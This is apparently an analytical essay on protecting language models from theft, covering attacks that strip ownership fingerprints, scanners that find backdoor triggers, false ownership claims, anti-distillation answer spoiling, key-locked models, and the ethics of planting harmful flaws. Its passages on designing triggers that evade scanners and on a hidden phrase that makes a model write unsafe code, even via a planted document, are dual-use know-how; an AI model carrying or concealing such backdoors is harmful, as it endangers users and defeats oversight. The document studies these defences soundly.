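*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* considers a thief who has a model's weights and sells access to it. He knows how the marking method works but not the secret questions, and he has no other model of the same quality. He wants the copy to stay useful to customers while failing the owner's test.

The researchers attacked ten schemes, mostly in Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They claim complete success against all ten in the abstract, but the best attack defeated every test question for only eight schemes, 94 per cent of them for another and 65 per cent for the last. The table below gives ranges because results also varied with the model and with how strictly the owner checked the replies. Loss of usefulness is the drop in average score on four tests of following instructions, mathematics, science and general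 knowledge.

| Kind of mark | Main weakness | Test questions defeated | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained questions and answers (four schemes) | The model is unusually confident of the planted answer, so software can filter it | 95–100% | Under 10%, often about 5% |
| Invented facts or phrases edited into the weights (two schemes) | The answer is still predictable enough to filter, though less easily | About 70–100% | Almost none to about 10% |
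| Questions found by automated search (three schemes) | The questions look like gibberish, so software can refuse them | About 100% | Little or none |
| A statistical pattern in answers on one subject (one scheme) | The pattern leaks into other answers, where a thief can learn it | 65% | About 8% |

An owner could reduce the model's overconfidence by training it less thoroughly on the planted answers. This would make the answers harder for a thief to spot, but the model would be more likely to forget them during ordinary fine-tuning.

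A looser check helps a little. If the reply must begin with the planted answer, the thief only has to change the beginning. When the owner accepted the planted word anywhere in the reply, the simplest attack on one scheme defeated only 38 per cent of the questions, but the strongest still defeated 87.5 per cent. A looser check also makes it easier for an unrelated model to match by accident.

A scheme reported to be robust can be defeated within months. *ImF*, published in March 2025, reported that its marks had high survival against several attacks, including one the paper introduced. By September, *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* had reported defeating the scheme completely. In January 2026, a paper by Fu and colleagues, co-written by all five of ImF's inventors, defeated it too. One of that paper's two new attacks suppressed an average of 78 per cent of ImF's marks,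 and the other suppressed all of them.

Fu and colleagues' attacks run the stolen model alongside two others, which tends to suppress any reply that only one of the three would give. Against the two other schemes they tested, the attacks suppressed between 98 and 100 per cent of the marks on average. The three models together usually did better on standard tests than the stolen model alone, but the two added models were about as capable as the stolen one. A thief who stole a leading model because he had nothing as good would have to add weaker models, which might lower the quality of the combined answers.

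Deliberate retraining can also remove some marks. Fu and colleagues tested an existing method that removed 90 to 100 per cent of the marks in their three schemes. But it needed different settings for each scheme, and a thief who doesn't know which kind of mark the model carries would have trouble choosing settings that remove it without harming the model.

A thief would do better if part of the owner's list leaked. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested a thief who had obtained half of the planted questions and answers. Enough training disabled the leaked marks entirely but did not reliably remove the others. An owner should therefore divide the planted questions into separate sets and reveal only one set at a time.

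An attack that removes every trigger in a small test might still leave some intact among thousands. If 2 per cent of triggers survive an attack, each independently of the others, a test of 16 would find no survivors about 72 per cent of the time, and a test of 128 would find none about 8 per cent of the time. At the same survival rate, an owner who could ask 500 trigger questions would get about ten planted answers.

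Those ten answers are useful if the planted answers are random words, because an innocent model would almost never give ten of them. But if they are sensible English phrases picked from three candidates, then under the cautious calculation an innocent model could match up to a third of them, so ten out of 500 would prove nothing. Sensible answers are harder for a thief to notice, but the owner needs many more of them to survive.

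Many of these attacks filter or replace the model's replies but don't change its weights, so the marks are still in the file. If the thief's copy leaked, the owner could run it without the filters and the triggers would work again.

### Tools that find hidden triggers

A trigger is a backdoor, and security researchers are trying to find backdoors because somebody could plant one that makes a model write unsafe code when its prompt contains a certain phrase, then offer the model for free download. In February 2026 Microsoft announced a scanner for such models. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works.

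The scanner needs only the model's files, not prior knowledge of the trigger. It relies on the fact that models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. When given almost no input, they often reproduce some of those examples, including the trigger. The software collects this text, picks out recurring strings and tests whether any of them makes the model behave suspiciously. For example, the model might ignore the rest of the question and give nearly the same reply every time.

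The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced one fixed reply, and it found a working trigger in 36. It also found one in five of six models with a backdoor for writing unsafe code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but with so few tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20 per cent. The scanner doesn't always need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the fixed reply about half the time.

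Microsoft's scanner may be less useful to a thief than these figures suggest. *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that it may miss triggers planted as fingerprints. The announcement doesn't explain why, but the training data suggest a likely reason. In the models Microsoft trained to give a fixed reply, the same trigger appeared in half of about 2,600 training examples, in front of many different questions. An owner's mark often consists of many complete questions, each with its own answer, so there may be no recurring string for the scanner to find. The early fingerprints that all contained the word "FINGERPRINT" and shared one answer would probably be easier to find.

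*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes another tool, which found phrases close in meaning to a trigger without setting it off. That could be enough for a thief, who might block the whole subject. *From Poisoned to Aware* describes training models to state their own triggers. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers defined by meaning rather than exact wording, such as a statement that the year is 2028. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

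Some harmless triggers can escape at least one kind of detection tool. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies Gaperon-8B, whose developers taught it during its original training to switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. The trigger's signal travels through the model separately from the features that normally identify a language, so a tool that searched the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

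Scanners that help an honest user check a downloaded model for hidden behaviour could also show a thief where the owner's mark is. But if developers design marks that no scanner can find, criminals can use the same designs to hide harmful triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to ignore near misses and respond only to the exact trigger, which would help both an owner and a saboteur.

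Publishing a tool like Microsoft's scanner protects users of openly available models, but it mainly creates a risk for owners who keep their weights private. Their honest customers can't use the scanner because they never receive the files, but somebody who has stolen the files can. Owners can still benefit by scanning their own models before release and replacing any marks the tool finds.

*BackFlush* (2026) proposes removing malicious backdoors while preserving the owner's watermark. This would be ideal for an honest user, but if software can tell the two apart without the owner's help, a thief may be able to do the same and target the watermark instead. A developer could avoid this by giving its list of triggers to an independent auditor, who could confirm in confidence that a suspicious trigger was harmless, although a thief could then try to steal the auditor's copy.

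### Accusing the wrong model

A dishonest accuser could also use these tests to claim a model he had nothing to do with, as Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution*. They surveyed 16 schemes for proving ownership, mostly designed for image models, and their attacks worked on every scheme they tested. Their false claims included one to the model behind Rekognition, Amazon's commercial image-recognition service.

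The attack uses adversarial examples, which are images with small changes that make a model give a chosen wrong answer. Changes that work on one model often work on others trained on similar data. A dishonest accuser can therefore prepare a set of altered images, claim that the wrong answers are his secret mark, and wait for a competitor to release a model. When a judge tests the competitor's model on the images, it gives many of those wrong answers, even though nobody copied anything.

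*FIT-Print* (2025) describes false claims that succeeded against three more recent tests. Language models are probably vulnerable too, because independently built models can share odd mistakes.

Registering a mark in advance solves part of the problem. If the developer deposits a coded commitment to the mark with a third party that records the date, nobody can find odd answers in a finished model and pass them off as a mark planted earlier. When two companies both claim a model, the judge can see which registered first.

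The owner has to register the model before the weights can leave its control. If a thief took an unregistered model, added his own mark and registered that, the record would support his claim. A registration date also does not stop the adversarial-example attack, because the accuser prepares his images before the competitor's model exists. Liu and colleagues assumed timestamped registration throughout, and their false claims still worked.

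A judge could reduce the remaining risk by testing the accuser's questions on several models that certainly didn't come from his. If those models also gave the planted answers, the questions would be useless as evidence. Another safeguard is a scheme called Chain&Hash, which uses a cryptographic calculation to pick the answers, so an accuser can't simply choose ones that other models already tend to give.

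The judge must also decide how many matches count as proof. If he requires only slightly more than unrelated models produce, he will catch copies that have lost most of their marks but accept more false claims. Requiring as many as known copies produce makes false claims harder, but a thief who removes a few marks may escape. Liu and colleagues consider an average of the two the most sensible choice in practice. The judge should set the number before seeing any accusation, or either side could argue for the number that suits it.

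Registration can't help once a mark has become public, because anyone who knows the secret questions and answers can quickly train another model to give the same answers. Someone who wanted to frame a company could put the mark into a free model and wait for the company to build on it. The company's model would then match the owner's genuine registration, even though the company had stolen nothing.

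A leaked mark could also spread through text on the internet. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of examples needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the size of the model. A few web pages repeating the owner's questions and answers might therefore be enough to mark a large model whose developer had never seen the original model.

A watermark in a model's wording can spread to other text without a leak. *DITTO* (2025) describes an attack that trains an openly available model on text from a watermarked one, then uses what that model learned to make other output look as if it came from the watermarked model's owner. A watermark in a rival's text therefore doesn't prove that the rival itself used the owner's output, since whoever supplied the text or model it built on may have done so.

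An owner can limit the damage by keeping most triggers secret. A match is still useful if the suspect model came out before the trigger became public, but it proves very little if the model came out afterward.

### A state thief and a much larger model

Most experiments on planted marks used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and Microsoft's scanner covered models with 270 million to 14 billion. Leading commercial models are probably far larger. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* also did not test models that use tools or reason at length before answering. Such reasoning could suppress a planted answer or reveal the trigger to the thief.

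The survival rates under ordinary changes are the least safe to apply to a leading model, because even among small models they range from 0% to 100%, depending mainly on the mark and the training data. A larger model might store a few planted answers with less disturbance to its other abilities, but these experiments don't establish whether it would.

The weaknesses are more likely to carry over to models of other sizes. A gibberish question looks odd whatever the model's size, and a memorized reply will probably still stand out. Filtering adds little to the cost of running a model, and Microsoft's scanner needs to run the model but not retrain it, so an intelligence service that can operate a stolen frontier model can afford both attacks. It can also hire people who have read the same papers as the owner.

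A state thief also has an easier task than the thieves in these experiments, who had to answer questions from strangers and keep paying customers happy. If he lets only his own staff use the model, he can leave every trigger in place. He might still want to remove them in case the copy leaks, but he could never be sure he had found them all, because only the owner knows how many there are.

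## Should a developer plant flaws that harm the thief?

A flaw that made a stolen model work badly would hurt a thief even if he kept the model to himself. This is the main appeal of harmful flaws to a developer, which has no other way to affect a copy it can't reach.

The CIA had an easier task in 1982 because it could alter the chips and drawings going to the Soviets without affecting the ones American customers bought. A developer serves its customers from the same weights that a thief would copy, so a flaw in those weights would harm the customers too. The Pentagon had a similar problem when it published false data on its weapons, since Congress could read the same figures as the KGB. To avoid harming customers, a developer has to put the flaw in a decoy that no customer uses, or behind a trigger or key that separates the thief's use from everyone else's.

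A harmful decoy might be an older model that the developer has trained to write subtly faulty code. No one seems to have published a test of this. The decoy would have to be good at most tasks to pass a comparison with the real service, so the thief would still get a fairly useful model.

### False records that only the owner can remove

The closest working equivalent of the Farewell goods protects a database instead of a model. Many AI products look up facts in a company's private records before they answer. Some companies keep these records as a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between entries, for example between a film and its director. *Making Theft Useless* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes AURA, which adds false facts to such a graph. The owner's software can filter them out with a secret key that a thief doesn't have.

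AURA first looks for the smallest set of entries that touches every link in the graph, so that almost any search will bring up something false. It then prepares several false facts for each of these entries. Some are wrong links between real entries, chosen by a program normally used to predict missing links. Others link to an invented entry, which has a plausible name from a language model and the same links as the real entry it imitates. AURA tests these candidates and keeps the one that changes the answers most.

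Every entry and link also carries an encrypted label showing whether it is false. The encryption has to be randomised so that identical labels look different once encrypted. Otherwise the thief would see only two kinds of label in the whole graph and could soon guess which one marked the false facts. The owner's software decrypts the labels on whatever a search returns and discards the false facts before passing the rest to the language model.

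Wang and colleagues tested AURA on four graphs with four language models. Without the key, every search retrieved at least one false fact, and the models failed on 94.3 to 95.6 per cent of the questions they had previously answered correctly. With the key, the answers were the same as before AURA added anything, but took between 1 and 14 per cent longer. The failures include refusals and answers that gave both the true fact and the false one, so some of them would have confused the thief without misleading him.

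The false facts were hard to remove. One graph about films contained 252,145 false facts, and two standard error-detection methods together caught 5.5 per cent of them. A stronger method removed 19.8 per cent, but the researchers had trained it on the original, clean graph, which no thief would have. Even after that removal, the thief's system failed on 82.3 per cent of the questions.

A thief who knew how AURA worked might do better by looking for pairs of entries with the same links, since one of each pair could be an imitation, but he would still have to work out which one was real. Checking a fact is often much cheaper than discovering it, so Wang and colleagues underrate a wealthy thief when they argue that anyone with enough experts to check a valuable graph could build his own. They cite an estimate that Cyc, a large database that experts built by hand, cost $5.71 per fact. If a thief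 could check each fact for 50 cents, he would save more than 90 per cent of that cost even if he checked everything.

AURA also depends on the key staying secret. The owner's software uses the key for every search, so an intruder who reaches the server that holds the graph may find the key as well.

The method doesn't work for model weights. A database owner can label a single false fact and remove it later, but training a model on a false fact spreads it over many weights that also serve other functions. The owner then has no separate item to filter out.

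### Answers that spoil a copy

A developer can also alter its model's answers so that a rival who trains on them gets a bad copy. The idea comes from image recognition, where a service often returns a probability for each possible label. Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz note in *Prediction Poisoning* (2019) that a thief could copy such a service for as little as $30 by sending it pictures and training a model on the results.

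Training a copy takes many small steps, each of which changes its weights to bring its answers closer to the service's. Orekondy and colleagues altered the probabilities so that each step would point as far as possible from the useful direction. They couldn't see the thief's model, so they calculated the direction with a stand-in model. The method reduced the accuracy of copies by 30 to 53 per cent on handwritten digits and by 13 to 28 per cent on pictures of birds, while reducing the service's own accuracy by 1 to 2 per cent. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) reports a successor that pushes the training steps further from the useful direction.

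A thief can avoid much of this by ignoring the probabilities and keeping only the most likely label. In many of the 2019 tests, copies trained on the label alone were less than one percentage point worse. If the label is always right, the thief still has good training data. To hurt him, the service must sometimes return a wrong label, and an honest customer may get it too.

Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, applied the idea to language models that write out their reasoning. Instead of choosing tokens by probability alone, their software gives every possible next token a score:

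score = (log p)/τ + λ × h

Here p is the probability the model gives the token, and τ controls how random the choice is. The number h is an estimate of how much learning that token would harm a copy, and λ is the weight the owner gives to spoiling the copy. To estimate h, the software makes a slightly worse version of a small stand-in model. It then gives a bonus to tokens that are more probable under the worse version than under the original stand-in.

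On mathematics problems, the owner's model could keep 70 per cent accuracy while a copy trained on its reasoning did worse than before that training. Simply making the answers more random had the same effect only when the owner's accuracy fell to 20 per cent. But 70 per cent is probably still a substantial loss, because Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, measured about 89 per cent for the same model, unaltered, on one of the two problem sets.

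Customers would also notice the spoiled text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that it often becomes ungrammatical, includes nonsense or repeats itself. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) gives examples of reasoning that switches to another language although the question is in English. A thief could also notice these faults and discard the worst passages.

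Ma and colleagues avoided most of this by having a second language model rewrite the reasoning while keeping the final answer and the general sense. Copies trained on the rewritten text scored below 20 per cent on both problem sets, a reduction of up to 61.3 per cent. Paraphrasing the text before training lowered the copies' scores further. The owner's accuracy rose, because the second model was much larger and corrected some of the first one's mistakes. A company with a leading model shouldn't expect that gain, since it would have no stronger model to do the rewriting.

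These experiments mostly measured the copy right after it had learned from the owner's answers, but a serious rival would probably keep training it. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) tested the method of Savani and colleagues at three strengths, which reduced the performance of the owner's model by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. They then trained the copies further by rewarding right answers to practice problems. Copies spoiled at the two lower strengths almost caught up with an unspoiled one. The damage lasted only at the highest strength, which made the owner's model nearly useless. Javaheri and colleagues think that even a 10 per cent loss would be too much for a company to accept.

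Their experiments used small copies and did not include the rewriting method, so that method might hold up better. It has the best published results, but Ma and colleagues concede that they tested it mainly against simple copying.

Spoiled answers, like most marks in the wording, do not protect against stolen weights if separate software does the spoiling. One method, DOGe, trains the defence into the model's final layer, so a stolen copy would carry it. But the version customers use would carry it too, and *Hiding in Plain Sight* describes reasoning that changes topic abruptly and is hard to follow.

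### Telling copiers from customers

A developer could try to send spoiled answers only to copiers, but they may be hard to tell from ordinary customers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach. The Hacker News (2026), a security news site, quotes Anthropic as saying that one network mixed its copying with unrelated customer requests to make detection harder.

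Even a good detector would make many mistakes under these conditions. Imagine a service with 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers. If the detector catches 90 per cent of the copiers and wrongly flags one honest customer in 1,000, it will flag 21,600 copiers and about 10,000 honest customers. Nearly a third of the accounts getting spoiled answers would belong to honest customers.

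Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that would make Claude's answers less useful for copying the model without making the service worse for customers. It is unclear whether it had implemented them. The Hacker News reported that it had, but in a passage quoted on Hacker News, an unrelated discussion forum, Anthropic said it was still developing them. The person who posted the passage called it extremely concerning.

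More detail emerged on 31 March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a routine update included an internal debugging file. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the leak and blamed human error in packaging the release. The company said the leak was not a security breach and exposed no sensitive customer data.

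The developer alex000kim (2026) found a setting called "fake_tools" in the code. A tool definition tells a model about an action it can request, such as reading a file. When the setting is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to add definitions of tools that don't exist. A rival who recorded the traffic and trained a model on it might get a model that tries to use these fake tools. Another developer, jamesheal, quotes the same lines of code, which show that the setting is off unless Anthropic turns it on remotely.

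Anthropic didn't mention fake tools in its statement to Nolan. Since the leak is confirmed and two people quote matching code, the setting very likely existed. The code shows what Claude Code could request, but not whether the server ever supplied fake tools or whether they spoiled anyone's model. alex000kim thought that a determined copier could find a way around the setting in about an hour and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

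A fake tool could be more useful for detecting copying than for sabotage. If a rival's model tried to call a tool that existed nowhere else, Anthropic would have evidence of copying, much as Rural did when its invented listings turned up in Feist's directory. But the fake tool's definition would also go into honest customers' sessions, where Claude might occasionally try to use it.

### Models that need a key

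A harmful flaw planted in the working weights would have to stay inactive for honest customers almost without exception. If one in 10 million ordinary questions set it off by accident, a service that answers a billion questions a day would give about 100 harmful answers daily. At the same rate, a thief who used his copy a million times a day would get one every ten days.

A more sensible approach is to make the model work badly unless it receives a secret key. *Identity Lock* (2025) describes language models that answer properly only after certain wake words, and reports tests on six openly available models and on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. A developer's own software could add the words to every customer's question, and a thief with only the weights would not know them.

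The key can also be part of the model or the machine that runs it. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025), the key is a small set of important weights, and the model is unusable until the owner restores their original values. *LLA* (2025) puts the key in the chip, and a chip with the wrong key mixes up the model's internal values. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (2025) adds locks to image models by editing the weights directly, so the owner can give every client a different lock.

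Work on locks is at an early stage. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey of image and video models, says that far fewer researchers have worked on locks than on watermarks. How well a lock protects a model also depends on where the thief breaks in. A locked file from a storage disk may be worthless to him, but if he copies the memory of a server that is answering customers, he may get the key along with the weights.

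Most of these locks also work poorly as sabotage, because a thief will notice at once that the stolen model produces nonsense, and he can go back for the key. To waste his time, the developer would have to make the locked model subtly unreliable. If the developer's software then failed to supply the key, customers would unknowingly get the unreliable version.

### Is the harm worth planting?

Harmful flaws could make theft less worthwhile, because a thief who expects them has to test what he steals and may still doubt it. Wang and colleagues make the strongest practical argument for such flaws, that false records spoil a thief's results even if he uses the stolen data in private.

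An AI thief's doubt about his copy would probably be weaker than the doubt Weiss hoped for in 1982. Soviet engineers often had no genuine sample to compare with a doctored one, but an AI thief can usually put the same questions to his copy and to the owner's public service. If the answers match on thousands of everyday tasks, he has good reason to trust the copy for those. He would still worry about a rare trigger, but a developer can create some of that worry by announcing that it keeps decoys, without planting a harmful trigger in the model its customers use.

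A harmful trigger is much more dangerous to its owner than a tracer if it leaks. When a tracer leaks, the owner loses some evidence. But if a secret phrase made a model write unsafe code, anyone who learned the phrase could use it against the owner's customers, perhaps by putting it in a document the model would read. A leaked key does less damage, because it makes the thief's copy work properly but doesn't make the customers' version misbehave.

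A company that plants a trigger also can't honestly promise its customers a model without hidden behaviour. Even if an auditor knew about the trigger, customers would have to take the auditor's word that nobody else could set it off. The company might not know everything it had changed. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* warns that retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways nobody can identify, especially when the retraining is meant to make it give wrong answers.

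Refusing to answer is a more honest option in some subjects, because a customer who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere. Javaheri and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has safeguards against answering cybersecurity questions, and that these reportedly stopped a rival from using it to improve its own model's cyber skills.

### Injury and retaliation

Matt Bivens, a former editor of The Moscow Times, attacked the pipeline operation in a 2004 column for that newspaper, *Farewell Dossier: Wrong in a Big Way*. He accused those involved of not caring whether the explosion killed nobody or thousands. The explosion very probably never happened, and Reed said the planners had expected only leaks. But gas leaks can kill people, so Bivens's objection also applies to the milder plan.

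Flaws planted to harm a thief could also harm people who never stole anything. The usual defense, which doesn't cover them, is that the thief chose the risk, so a company that steals a model and loses a year's work because of it has little right to complain. Wang and colleagues illustrate AURA with a drug company's graph of compounds, genes and diseases. If a thief used the false records to develop a medicine, patients in a trial could suffer for a theft they knew nothing about. A stolen model might also leak, as Mistral's did, and end up with people who don't know it is stolen or faulty.

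The owner can reduce this danger by choosing flaws that waste time rather than cause accidents. A model that does poor research is less likely to hurt a bystander than one that writes faulty control software. But even the effects of wasted research are hard to control, as the false work on nerve agents may have shown.

Bivens also thought the sabotage met the definition of an act of war. He asked how Americans would have felt if the Soviets had engineered an explosion in Oklahoma or Louisiana in 1983. Moscow could have responded in kind, taken its case to the United Nations, or even mistaken the blast for a nuclear attack. Safire had written as if the KGB would be too embarrassed to complain. There is no known Soviet complaint, but that is little evidence of how Moscow would have reacted to a real disaster.

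Bivens pointed out that the plan was supposed to make the Soviets doubt all their stolen technology, so they had to be able to link the explosion to that technology. They would then also have known whom to blame. He goes too far in saying that the Americans designed the blast to be traced to them, because Weiss wanted the flaws to work whether or not anyone found them. But AI developers do face this problem. A rival government that finds a harmful flaw in a stolen model will distrust its other stolen models, and it will also know which company to hold responsible. If the flaw has disrupted a power station or a military system, that government may not care that the theft came first.

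The CIA at least had Reagan's approval for the risk it took. A company that sabotaged a model it expected a foreign intelligence service to steal could provoke retaliation against its country, and its government might learn of the plan only afterwards.
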